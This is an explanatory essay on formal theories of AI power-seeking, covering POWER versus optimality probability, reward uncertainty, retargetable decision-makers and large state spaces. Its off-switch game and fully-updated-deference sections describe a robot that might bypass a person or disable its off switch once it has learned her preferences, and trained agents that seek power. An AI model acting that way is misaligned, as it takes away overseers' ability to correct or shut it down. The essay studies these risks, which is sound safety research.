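An action that leads to a state with more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards and γ → 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

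Adding a transition from x to the hub, h, gives the same numbers in the fork. At x, the agent can now stay or move to h, the same choice it had at the start. The POWER of x rises from 1/2 to 2/3 + γ²/12, which tends to 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while the hub's POWER stays at 2/3. Going left is therefore more POWER-seeking than going right at every discount rate above 0.

The new door does not change the best first move. If the agent plans to stay at x, it compares the same scores as before. If it plans to end up at y or z, going through x is better only if x is worth more per step than the route through the hub, and then staying at x is better still. Right is therefore still optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/6.

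The two measures disagree because optimality probability measures only how often an action is best, while POWER also depends on how much reward is at stake. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a median and a mean. Going Left is the wrong choice more often than going Right, but it loses less reward when it is wrong. Suppose γ = 0.99, R(h) = 0.2 and the better terminal state is worth 0.9. If x is worth 0.6, Right is optimal, but going through x first loses only about 0.003 reward per step. If x is worth 1, Left is optimal, and going Right loses about 0.107 per step because the agent can never come back.

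This mismatch also holds for orbits, where an action can seek more POWER in most of every orbit without being optimal for most reward functions. But the two measures agree when the actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with the larger set then tends both to be average-optimal and to seek more POWER at γ = 1. Turner and colleagues think such choices are fairly common in environments with irreversible actions.

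### Counting every rearrangement equally

"Most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is a choice, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They also suspect that designers who want a good reward function may struggle to find one in the orbit that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

The larger the majority of arrangements that favour Right, the more unequal the weights must be to overturn it. In our orbit of 60, at a discount rate above 0.9, 40 arrangements favour Right and 20 favour Left. If designers are three times as likely to choose each arrangement that favours Left as each one that favours Right, Left is optimal with probability 60%. With a million terminal states behind the hub, they would have to favour the arrangements for Left by a factor of about a million to make the odds even.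 That condition is hard to meet if designers choose nearly at random, but easy if they aim for x.

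## What does an agent do when it is unsure of its own reward?

So far, the agent has known its reward and only the onlooker has been uncertain about it. Now the agent has only a probability distribution D over reward functions, and it tries to earn as much as it can under the true one. D might come from the agent's designers or from watching someone who knows the task. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir derive such a distribution by combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions. The agent's best policy depends on whether and when it will learn more about its reward.

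### An agent that never learns more

Because value is linear in reward, the agent can replace D with its mean reward vector and solve an ordinary MDP, as the robot with the smudged label did. Two distributions with the same mean lead to the same behaviour, however much they differ in spread. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this well known, but stresses that it assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward. This means the agent can't even see the rewards it collects. Most reinforcement learning agents do see them, but *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) calls observable reward a "convenient fiction". Outside simple tasks, the reward stands for what some person wants, and nobody can observe that directly.

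In the fork with uniform rewards, every state has a mean reward of 1/2, so every policy earns 1/2 per step on average and the agent is indifferent. It is still indifferent when the hub leads to 100 terminal states, although at γ = 0.9 the onlooker would then think Right has a 94% chance of being optimal.

### Learning the reward after the first step

Suppose instead that someone tells the agent its reward function after its first step. The agent can't use this information at x, but at the hub it can pick the better of y and z, whose average reward is 2/3. Left is still worth 1/2 on the per-step scale we have used for the fork, and Right is worth 1/2 + γ/6, by the same calculation as for the onlooker. The agent therefore strictly prefers Right at every γ above 0. If it learned its reward function one step later, it would have to choose between y and z before knowing which was better, and it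 would be indifferent between Left and Right again.

The delivery robot also switches from Left to Right if a directory in the lobby names the correct office, because this raises Right's score from 0.56 to 0.83, above Left's 0.6. If the directory is legible only with probability p, Right scores 0.56 + 0.27p, so the robot should choose Right once p exceeds about 0.15.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, solve the general case, in which the agent learns its reward at some step t that doesn't depend on what it does. Write R̄ for the mean reward. The expected value of the agent's policy, multiplied by 1−γ, is then

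(1−γ)·E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹·POWER(sₜ)].

Until the agent learns its reward, it collects mean reward. From then on, it collects what an informed agent can get from the state it has reached, which is that state's POWER. If all states have the same mean reward, every policy collects the same reward in the first period, so the agent should try to have high discounted POWER when it learns its reward.

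If the agent has the same chance p of learning its true reward at every step, the problem is an ordinary MDP. The reward of a state becomes (1−p) times its mean reward plus p times its average optimal value, and the discount rate becomes (1−p)γ. Suppose the robot can wait in the lobby, where a colleague who knows the address turns up with probability 1/2 at each step. Right is then worth 0.77 if the robot waits until the colleague comes, compared with 0.70 if it had only one chance to ask.

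Turner and colleagues developed this theory to explain why an agent should avoid side effects. A robot told to cross a room may break the furniture if going through it is fastest. If the robot treats its orders as only an estimate of what its designer wants, and expects a correction later, it has a reason to leave the furniture intact.

### The agent's value and the onlooker's probability

The value of Right to this agent, 1/2 + γ/6, is also the onlooker's probability that Right is optimal under uniform rewards. This is a coincidence, because the chance that a draw falls below a given score equals that score only when the draw is uniform between 0 and 1. Doubling every reward would double the value but leave the probability unchanged.

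The two numbers also differ if we keep rewards between 0 and 1 but make high rewards more common, so that the chance of a reward below u is u². At γ = 0.9, Right is then worth 0.79 and Left 0.67, while the probability that Right is optimal is 0.64.

They can even favour different actions. In the version of the fork with an extra door from x to the hub, with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, the onlooker should still bet on Right. But an agent that learns its reward after the first step should go Left, which is worth 0.71 to it, compared with 0.65 for Right.

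### When a person holds the information

These calculations assume that the agent receives information about its reward wherever it goes. If it has to visit someone to get that information, having more options adds no value in places where it can't. Suppose the agent can choose between a large hub with 100 terminal states and nobody to ask, and a small hub with two terminal states and a clerk who knows the reward function. Under uniform rewards, the large hub is worth 1/2 and the small one is worth 1/2 + γ/6, so the agent should choose the small hub.

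Researchers study such situations as assistance games. In the definition that *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) uses, a human and a robot act in a shared environment to achieve the human's objective, which the robot doesn't know at first. The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is a very small example. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot has three choices:

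- act at once and bypass her, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot believes U is 4 with probability 3/4 and −6 with probability 1/4. Acting at once is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 on average. If the robot waits and the person allows the action exactly when it is good for her, the average is 3. In general, waiting for a rational person is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly best whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The hub has value for the same reason, because someone chooses after learning the facts.

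The result holds only if the person's choice depends on U and she chooses well enough. If lightning struck the switch a quarter of the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth only three quarters of 1.5. If she makes the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is worth 3 − 4.5ε, so the robot does better to bypass her once ε exceeds 1/3. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the comparison to any belief about U and any error rates. The robot should act at once if the expected loss from her stopping good actions exceeds the expected harm she would prevent by stopping bad ones.

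The robot also has to be uncertain. If it is sure that U is 4, any chance of a mistake by the person makes waiting worse than acting. This can be the right verdict. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also work out the case where the robot's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and variance σ², and the person allows the action with a probability π(U) that rises smoothly with U. The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is

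σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·P(she overrides the robot's best guess).

The first term is the value of the information in the human's choice. It tends to grow as the robot becomes less certain or as her choices follow U more closely. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overrides were random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find in simulations that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Too much uncertainty keeps it from getting much done, while overconfidence makes it hard to correct. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Carey showing that a robot whose prior is wrong about the person's values or rationality may still resist correction.

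### The objection from other sources of information

The main objection is called the problem of fully updated deference. The robot in the game values the person's control only as a source of information, so if it can get that information another way, it has no further reason to leave her in control. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, to the research programme of Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

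If the person in our example errs 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 2.55. The robot would get 3 if it could disable the switch, study her until it knew whether U was positive, and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Once the robot has learned all it can, its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect its behaviour, because it maximises its mean reward like the agent at the start of this section.

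How much it matters that the robot stops deferring depends on its prior and on how it interprets human behaviour. If both are right, the person loses nothing, since the robot now serves her aims better than her own error-prone decisions would. If they are wrong, the robot may study her for years and settle on the wrong reward function. When she then tries to switch it off, the robot has already taken such behaviour into account and has no reason to stop. She needs the switch in exactly this case, so the objection that uncertainty about reward can't replace getting the prior right seems correct. Uncertainty does give the robot a reason to accept correction while correction is its best source of information.

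*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions a more basic assumption of assistance games, that the person has a utility function for the robot to discover. If some of her values can't be compared with one another, there may be no such function, and a probability distribution over candidate functions doesn't allow for that possibility.

### Choosing without probabilities

An agent may know only that each reward lies in some interval, with no probabilities to average over. One option is to maximise the worst-case value, a rule called maximin. Another is to minimise the largest possible regret, where the regret of a policy under a reward function is the value it loses compared with the best policy for that reward function:

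regret(f, r) = max over g of g·r − f·r,

where g ranges over all visit distributions the agent could achieve.

For the fork at γ = 0.9, let R(x) lie between 0.5 and 0.7, R(h) between 0.1 and 0.3, R(y) between 0.4 and 1, and R(z) between 0.2 and 0.4. The scores are again per step and exclude the start state.

| Course of action | Lowest score | Highest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
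| Right, then y | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Right, then z | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Maximin picks Left, which guarantees 0.5. Visit counts are never negative, so the worst case for any policy is that every reward is at its lower bound, and the agent only has to solve the MDP with rewards set to those bounds. The upper bounds have no effect, so the agent would go Left even if R(y) could be as high as 1,000.

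Under minimax regret, the agent chooses "Right, then y". Left can fall short of the best policy by as much as 0.93 − 0.5 = 0.43, when y turns out very good and x poor. "Right, then y" can fall short by at most 0.7 − 0.37 = 0.33, in the opposite case. Regan and Boutilier consider maximin too conservative. They prefer minimax regret because it penalises a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that function.

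Suppose R(z) also lies between 0.4 and 1, so that the hub leads to two promising states instead of one. The agent may now pick y when z is far better, with a regret of up to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it has to choose a single course of action, it minimizes its largest regret by going Left, where that regret is 0.43. Making z more promising has therefore led the agent to avoid the hub, because it can't tell whether y or z is better.

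If the agent may randomise, as Regan and Boutilier allow, it goes Left about 12% of the time and to each of y and z about 44% of the time. Its largest expected regret is then only 0.29. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that randomising has the same advantage when a decision-maker chooses between two treatments and can't tell which is better.

Regan and Boutilier also use regret to decide what to ask the person whose reward it is. The agent asks whether a particular reward is above the middle of its interval, choosing rewards with wide intervals in states that the relevant policies visit often. In the example with the table, it would ask whether R(y) is at least 0.7. If the answer is yes, the largest regret of "Right, then y" falls from 0.33 to 0.06. If the answer is no, the agent switches to Left, whose largest regret is now 0.16. The agent never needs to ask about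 z, because z can't be best.

In tests on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 such questions on average. At that point, the intervals still had about 68% of their original total length, so an agent can be sure of its best policy while most of its reward function remains unknown.

A minimax-regret policy is harder to compute than the mean-reward policy. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the best deterministic policy for a finite set of possible MDPs is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that solves every case efficiently. They also study agents that learn which MDP is true just before they start, but can only choose from a few policies prepared in advance. In their experiments, adding a second prepared policy reduced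 regret more than adding any later one, often to nearly zero. For example, if the delivery robot has only one prepared policy, the best it can do is go Left, with a regret of 0.23. If it has one policy for each office and someone cleans the label just before the robot sets off, its regret is zero.

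## Do the results hold for agents that are not optimal?

Swapping the rewards of x and y reversed the agent's choice because the agent always took the best option. Few trained agents do this, and some are deliberately designed not to. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (NeurIPS 2022), Turner and Tadepalli showed that most of the argument holds without optimality, as long as rearranging the agent's goals can change what it chooses.

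Suppose that the agent in the fork cares only about which terminal state it reaches, so discounting doesn't matter. It can then reach x by choosing Left, or either y or z by choosing Right.

### What it takes to redirect a choice

A decision function p(X | θ) gives the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set X when its goal parameter is θ. Usually θ lists one utility for each outcome. The function can describe either an agent's deliberation or a training process that takes in a reward function and produces an agent.

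Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as {x} and {y, z}. The function is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ of the entries of θ such that, for every θ,

if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φθ) < p(B | φθ).

A utility maximiser in the fork meets this condition, because whenever x is strictly the best outcome, swapping the utilities of x and y makes y strictly the best.

This condition implies that A can't have the majority in any orbit (the set of all rearrangements of one parameter). If the agent is more likely to choose A for some member of an orbit, φ turns that member into one in the same orbit for which B is more likely. Two different members can't become the same one, because φ only rearranges entries and can be reversed. So B is more likely for at least as many members as A is. The earlier proof for optimal policies needed a swap that undoes itself, because we had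 to derive the redirection from the layout of the environment. Here we assume the redirection, so any permutation works.

The majority can be larger if n different permutations φ₁, …, φₙ all redirect the choice and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, even when they start from different ones. If m members of an orbit favour A, the permutations then produce n·m different members that favour B, so at least n times as many members favour B as favour A. When only some parameters are possible, the permuted ones must be possible too.

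The extra condition matters. Suppose an agent goes Left when the utilities of (x, y, z) are (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) or (3, 2, 1), and goes Right for the other three arrangements. Exchanging the utilities of x and y, or of x and z, always redirects it from Left to Right. But applying both exchanges to the three Left arrangements produces each Right arrangement twice, so the orbit still splits three to three.

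### Rules that depend only on the values of the options

Many decision rules depend only on how good each outcome is, not on which outcome it is. For such rules, we can prove a two-to-one majority for Right in the fork. We assume that the agent always ends up in x, y or z, so their probabilities add up to 1. If the agent is more likely to go Left than Right, x has a probability above 1/2. If we swap the utilities of x and y, y gets that probability, so Right becomes more likely. Swapping x and z has the same effect. No parameter can result from both swaps, because y and z can't both have a probability above 1/2. With k terminal states behind the hub, the same argument gives a majority of at least k to 1.

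Boltzmann choice is a common model of an agent that usually prefers better options but makes mistakes. The agent picks each outcome with probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is the outcome's utility and T is the temperature. At low temperatures the agent comes close to maximising utility, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost at random.

Let the three utilities be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. At T = 0.1, the exponentials are about 8,103, 403 and 20, which gives probabilities of 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. There are six ways to assign the utilities to x, y and z. The agent goes Right with probability 0.05 in the two where x gets 0.9, and with probability 0.95 or more in the other four, so a majority of the assignments favor Right.

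At T = 1 the exponentials are 2.46, 1.82 and 1.35, and the probabilities are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The agent is more likely to go Right in all six arrangements, even when x is the best outcome, because the probabilities of y and z then add up to 0.56. The same is true at every temperature above about 0.62.

The table compares this rule with several others. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that are good enough, here those worth at least 0.5. A quantiliser samples at random from the top fraction of its options, which some researchers have proposed as a safer alternative to maximising. With three equally likely outcomes, the top half contains all of the best outcome's probability and half of the second best's, so the quantiliser picks these two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

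| Rule | P(Right) if x is worth 0.9 | P(Right) if x is worth 0.6 | P(Right) if x is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Satisfice, threshold 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Quantilise, top half | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Best of two random draws | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Minimise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column covers two of the six arrangements. Under every rule, the arrangements that strictly favour Right outnumber those that strictly favour Left by at least two to one. The satisficer is indifferent in four arrangements and favours Right in the other two. Every row averages 2/3 because, over all six arrangements, a rule that ignores labels picks each of the three terminal states equally often, and two of them are on the right.

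Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of the result for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. It requires that the options in B contain n copies of those in A, in the sense used earlier for visit distributions, and that the swaps involved leave the agent's full set of options unchanged.

The word "seek" in the paper's title looks too strong given the last row of the table. An agent that minimises its utility goes Right just as often as one that maximises it, and so does an agent that has no preferences and picks a terminal state at random. All three go Right because most of the outcomes are there. The hub is also useful to a maximiser, but the theorem doesn't need this.

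### Rules that nothing redirects

An agent that goes Left regardless of its parameter is not retargetable from Left to Right. It favours Left for every parameter in every orbit, so no orbit has a majority of parameters that favour Right. Similarly, a system that copies human demonstrations can't be retargeted through a utility function it never uses, since rearranging the utilities doesn't change what it copies.

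Retargetability is defined in one direction only. An agent that always goes Right is technically retargetable from Left to Right, because no parameter makes it favour Left. So an agent whose behaviour is fixed isn't necessarily safe, since it may acquire resources under every parameter.

The results hold for some quantilisers but not others. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for quantilisers that sample from a uniform distribution over options. Suppose instead that the agent's starting distribution gives x a probability of 0.9 and the other two outcomes 0.05 each, perhaps because people in its position usually go Left. If the agent samples from the top half of this distribution and x is the worst outcome, y and z fill only a fifth of that half, so the agent still picks x with probability 0.8. It favours Left in all six arrangements. A strong enough bias towards particular outcomes can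 therefore remove the majority that favours Right, but it also makes the agent harder to direct to y when we want y.

Optimal agents can fail the condition too. In our earlier orbit of 60, the discounted agent with γ = 0.5 went Left in 32 arrangements, so no single permutation can always redirect it from Left to Right. Tarsney says the power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the decision situations that agents face, and dropping optimality doesn't remove those assumptions.

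### Montezuma's Revenge

Whether a learning algorithm is retargetable depends partly on what it can find. Suppose that the path from the hub to y and z passes through 20 pairs of doors, and that choosing the wrong door in any pair sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses doors at random has about a one in a million chance of getting through on each attempt. After 1,000 attempts it has almost certainly never reached y or z, so swapping their rewards with x's can't teach it to go there.

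The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is a large-scale example of this kind of problem. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects items, and rewards are so rare that the game became a standard test of exploration. Turner and Tadepalli use it to discuss several procedures, with proofs for some of them.

They begin with the agent's first action, which can be up, down, left, right or jump. Suppose the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Then at least four times as many reward functions lead it to choose another action as lead it to choose down, by the argument we used for the fork. They prove the same for a simple learner that tries actions repeatedly and settles on the one that looks best. Suppose it makes 100 trials and on each one, with probability ε, tries one of the four actions that currently look worse. Its chance of never trying the best action is at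 most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 8% for ε = 0.1. The learner therefore behaves enough like a maximiser for the swaps to change which action it settles on.

This result is about actions, and what most actions lead to can be the opposite of what most outcomes require. If every first action except down killed the player, an agent that we could redirect only between actions would usually die at once. An agent that we could redirect between long-run outcomes would usually go down and live. Random choice also depends on whether the agent chooses among actions or outcomes. In the fork, an agent that tosses a coin at the start goes Left half the time, while one that picks a terminal state at random and walks there goes Left a third of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

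For outcomes, the paper considers a reward that depends only on the screen at step 1,000. The player can produce some screens without leaving the first room, and others only by leaving. If n times as many screens require leaving as don't, an agent that maximises the reward leaves the room by a majority of at least n to 1, with n rounded down. The paper proves this result but doesn't count the screens. It argues informally that n is large, because there are more places, scores and inventories to display beyond the first room.

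A designer would also not write a reward with a separate number for every possible screen, so Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward with four weights, one each for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. The player can get only a key in the first room, but can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet after leaving it. When all four weights are positive, a perfect maximiser leaves the room by a majority of at least three to one. This majority is much smaller than for arbitrary rewards over screens, because there are only four weights to rearrange.

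For learning algorithms that have to discover these items by playing, the case is less formal:

- DQN, an algorithm from 2015 that learns the value of each action with a neural network, is not retargetable away from the first room. Published tests gave it a score of zero, so Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never even reaches the first key. It would therefore receive the same rewards in training, namely none, whatever the four weights were.
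- A hypothetical algorithm that can explore three more rooms and find the sword there is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more, exchanging the weights of key and sword sends it out.
- Go-Explore, which remembers how to return to places it has found and explores onwards from them, is probably more retargetable still. This is a judgement based on its ability to explore, and they give no proof.

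*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore substantially outperformed the human record of 1.2 million points, which is strong evidence of its ability under the game's own scoring. Retargetability requires that the algorithm follow other reward functions equally well, and a high score under one doesn't establish that. The paper also reports that one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards faster, because losing a life carried no penalty. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, and a bug in the software then kept it from going on to the next level. In this case, more skill at the game led to fewer remaining options, contrary to the expectation that capable agents protect themselves. However, a result from one reward function can't refute a claim about most reward functions.

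Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since an algorithm is useful in practice partly because it can learn many different tasks. If so, they expect sufficiently advanced training to produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. They think the agents of 2022 posed no such danger only because those agents couldn't learn the long sequences of actions that seeking power requires.

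They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a decision function with a majority for B as it runs longer will have that majority after some finite time. This holds for a single orbit without ties. The orbit has finitely many members, and the preference at each one stops changing after some step, so the majority is in place once the last preference is final. But there are infinitely many orbits, and there may be no single finite time that is long enough for all of them.

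### What a majority of settings leaves open

The number of parameter settings that lead to each choice depends on how we describe the parameter. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is an agent with a setting from 1 to 6 that chooses A at setting 1 and B otherwise, which gives B a majority of five to one. If someone rebuilt the control so that settings 1 to 5 led to A and setting 6 led to B, the agent could still choose either, but A would have the five-to-one majority.

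Nor do these majorities always add up to a ranking. Suppose a control has three positions and the agent chooses among three options with these probabilities:

| Position | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Option 1 is more likely than option 2 in two of the three positions, option 2 is more likely than option 3 in two, and option 3 is more likely than option 1 in two. No option is more likely than both others in most positions.

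As before, the theorem weights every rearrangement equally, and it doesn't predict which parameters training will produce. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Retargetability bears more directly on the second claim because it concerns what agents choose. But training shapes the goals an agent learns, so they are not a random draw from all possible rewards, as Krakovna and Kramar (2023) point out in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*.

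## What changes when the state space is large?

The fork has five states, and none is more than two steps from the start. A delivery robot in a building, or a program that plays a video game, faces far more states, most of them many steps away. We can enlarge the fork in several ways to see which earlier results still hold.

### Options at a distance

Suppose that going Right leads down a corridor. The agent passes through d states in a row, the last of which is the hub, and then picks one of k end states. Left still leads straight to x. On the per-step scale that we used for the fork, the corridor states have weights 1−γ, (1−γ)γ, (1−γ)γ² and so on, and the chosen end state has the remaining weight, γᵈ. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that Right is optimal is again its average score:

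P(Right) = (1−γᵈ)/2 + γᵈ·k/(k+1).

The original fork has d = 1 and k = 2. With three end states, the probabilities are:

| States before the end | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The share of its advantage that Right keeps depends on the corridor's length relative to the effective horizon. When the two are about equal, γᵈ is roughly 0.37 and Right keeps about a third of its advantage. When the corridor is five horizons long, Right keeps less than 1%. Adding end states can't make up for this loss, because the best of them is worth at most 1, so P(Right) never exceeds 1/2 by more than γᵈ/2. At γ = 0.9 and d = 100, a trillion end states raise P(Right) only about 0.00001 above 1/2.

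For a corridor of any fixed length, P(Right) still tends to k/(k+1) as γ approaches 1. But for an agent with γ = 0.99 in a corridor of 100 states, the limit is 0.75, while the true probability is 0.59.

Distance has this effect because the agent has no choices in the corridor. Suppose instead that every room on the right has two doors, each leading to a new room, until the agent reaches an end state. An agent that always enters the better of the next two rooms gets an average reward of 2/3 at every step after the first room. Right's average score is at least (1−γ)/2 + 2γ/3, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.9, however far away the end states are. So a large environment can favour Right even for a fairly impatient agent, if the choices start soon.

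### Rewards built from features

With a million states, independent rewards require a million separate numbers. People who design rewards usually score states on a few features instead, such as speed, energy use or distance from a target. The reward is then

R(s) = w·φ(s),

where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights.

Suppose noise is the only feature, the post room x is noisier than all k offices behind the hub, and the weight w on noise is equally likely to be positive or negative. If γ is close enough to 1, the robot goes Left to x, the noisiest place, when w is positive, and Right to the quietest office when w is negative. Left is therefore optimal half the time, however many offices there are. If x were quieter than one office and noisier than another, Left would never be optimal.

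With several features, each end state is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The convex hull of these points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. A very patient agent can strictly prefer an end state for some reward weights w only if its point is a corner of the hull. The weights that favour that corner form a cone, which is wider when the corner is sharper. The same rule holds at any discount rate if we replace the end states' features with each policy's discounted sum of features. This sum takes the place of the visit distribution when rewards depend on features.

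Independent rewards are the special case in which every state has its own feature. Each end state is a corner, all the corners are equally sharp, and x is optimal with probability only 1/(k+1). With fewer features, the number of features can matter more than the number of states. Suppose that all the offices lie within distance 1 of a central point, that x lies at distance 2 from it, and that w points in a random direction. Left is optimal whenever w is within 60° of the direction from the centre to x. The probability that w falls within this angle is 1/2 for one feature, 1/3 for two, 1/4 for three and about 6% for ten. Adding offices inside the same region can't lower these probabilities.

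Such an x is unusual. If x's features came from the same distribution as the offices' features, x would be no more likely than any office to be the best, and Left would be optimal with probability 1/(k+1), whatever the number of features. In the noise example with 100 offices, x would be the noisiest or the quietest room with probability 2/101, and Left would be optimal in half of those cases, so with probability 1/101. But shutdown probably does have unusual features. A robot that is switched off uses no energy, makes no noise and doesn't move, so shutdown could easily be a sharp corner.

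When rewards are computed from features, a majority of an orbit can also consist almost entirely of reward functions that the designer cannot express. Suppose that all 101 rooms have different noise levels. If we take a reward of the form w times noise and rearrange its values among the rooms, we get 101! reward functions. Right can be optimal for nearly all of them, but the designer's formula can express only one or two. Turner and Tadepalli's item-collecting example avoids this problem because it rearranges the four item weights instead of the rewards of screens.

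### What counts as a state?

The list of states may seem arbitrary. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (also published as *MDPs are not subjective*), Turner quotes an objection from a forum user called ofer. Suppose a student describes every action she takes in a blog that nobody reads, and we count the blog's content as part of the state. Different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state. The map of the environment becomes a tree in which every state has the same number of successors, and all states have the same POWER.

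We can do this to the fork by giving the agent two buttons and adding a log of every button press to the state. At x, both buttons leave the agent in place, but each adds a different log entry. The trees behind Left and Right now have the same shape, so we can swap them, and neither action has a majority in any orbit.

Turner once accepted the objection but came to think it was wrong. People who train an agent choose how its input encodes the state and how its output encodes actions. If what the agent sees next depends only on its present input and action, these encodings and the task's dynamics determine the MDP. The claim that Pac-Man's death to the red ghost is really five googolplex different states is about the encoding, so we can check it, and it is false. Turner grants that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because dying would lead to so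 many possible final states.

This reply is convincing about how many states a given agent has, but it does not settle how the reward treats them. If a robot's input includes a log of its commands, its MDP is the tree, and the theorems do not show that most reward functions favor Right. But if its reward ignores the log, the robot behaves as it would without one. The encoding determines which distinctions a reward function could make, and we still need a prior over which of them it makes.

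Language models are an example of such a tree in practice. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) model the state as the text so far and an action as the next token (a word or part of a word). Each action adds its token to the text, so the state records every earlier action. If each finished text had an unrelated reward, swapping the texts that follow two ordinary tokens would show that neither token has a majority. The action that ends the text is the only exception, because it leaves one possible result while an ordinary token leaves many. But the rewards that Ayoub and colleagues use are related across texts, because they depend only on whether the answer is correct.

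### Rewards over whole histories

A more general objection is that a utility function may depend on the agent's whole history. Suppose that behind the hub are two rooms, and that for 50 steps the agent can choose which one to be in. At x, its buttons do nothing for those 50 steps. The strength of the tendency to go Right depends on what the utility function can distinguish:

- If only the long-run average reward of the places matters, there are three places to end up, and Right is optimal in at least two thirds of every orbit.
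- If each sequence of places has its own utility, Right leads to 2⁵⁰ sequences and Left to one. When all the utilities differ, Left is optimal in only about one in 10¹⁵ rearrangements.
- If each sequence of places and button presses has its own utility, both first moves lead to 2⁵⁰ sequences, and the majority disappears.

If histories include actions, we can also make any policy optimal by giving the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes for its history so far, and 0 otherwise. Even a robot that twitches aimlessly is optimal for some utility function of this kind. So knowing only that an agent maximises *some* utility function over its histories doesn't rule out any behaviour.

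Turner's reply about encodings doesn't fully answer this objection. It excludes history-based rewards if the agent's input and reward depend only on the present scene, but an agent with a memory may have goals about what it has done. To predict that an agent will keep its options open, we need a reason to think it cares mainly about outcomes rather than the actions themselves. The theorems assume that it does, though the way people write rewards may provide a reason to think so.

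### Uneven chances break the symmetry

The theorems of Turner and colleagues allow random transitions, but they require one action's visit distributions to contain an exact copy of the other's. In a large environment, such a copy rarely arises by chance. If Left leads to either of two states with equal probability, and an option on the right leads to its two states with probabilities 51% and 49%, relabelling the states cannot make the two distributions match.

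Larger differences can reverse the majority. Suppose that the agent maximises its long-run average reward and that Left leads to x for certain. Right leads to a choice between two doors, and behind each door a coin toss decides which of two end states the agent reaches. We assign the rewards 1, 1, 0.6, 0 and 0 to the five end states in every possible order, which gives 30 arrangements:

- If x has 1, Left is optimal in all 12 arrangements, because the better door is worth at most 0.8.
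- If x has 0.6, Left is optimal in 4 of 6 arrangements. Right wins only if both 1s are behind the same door.
- If x has 0, Right is optimal in all 12.

Left is therefore optimal in 16 arrangements and Right in 14, even though Right offers two choices and four end states. The value of each door is the average of two rewards, so it is rarely as high as a single high reward.

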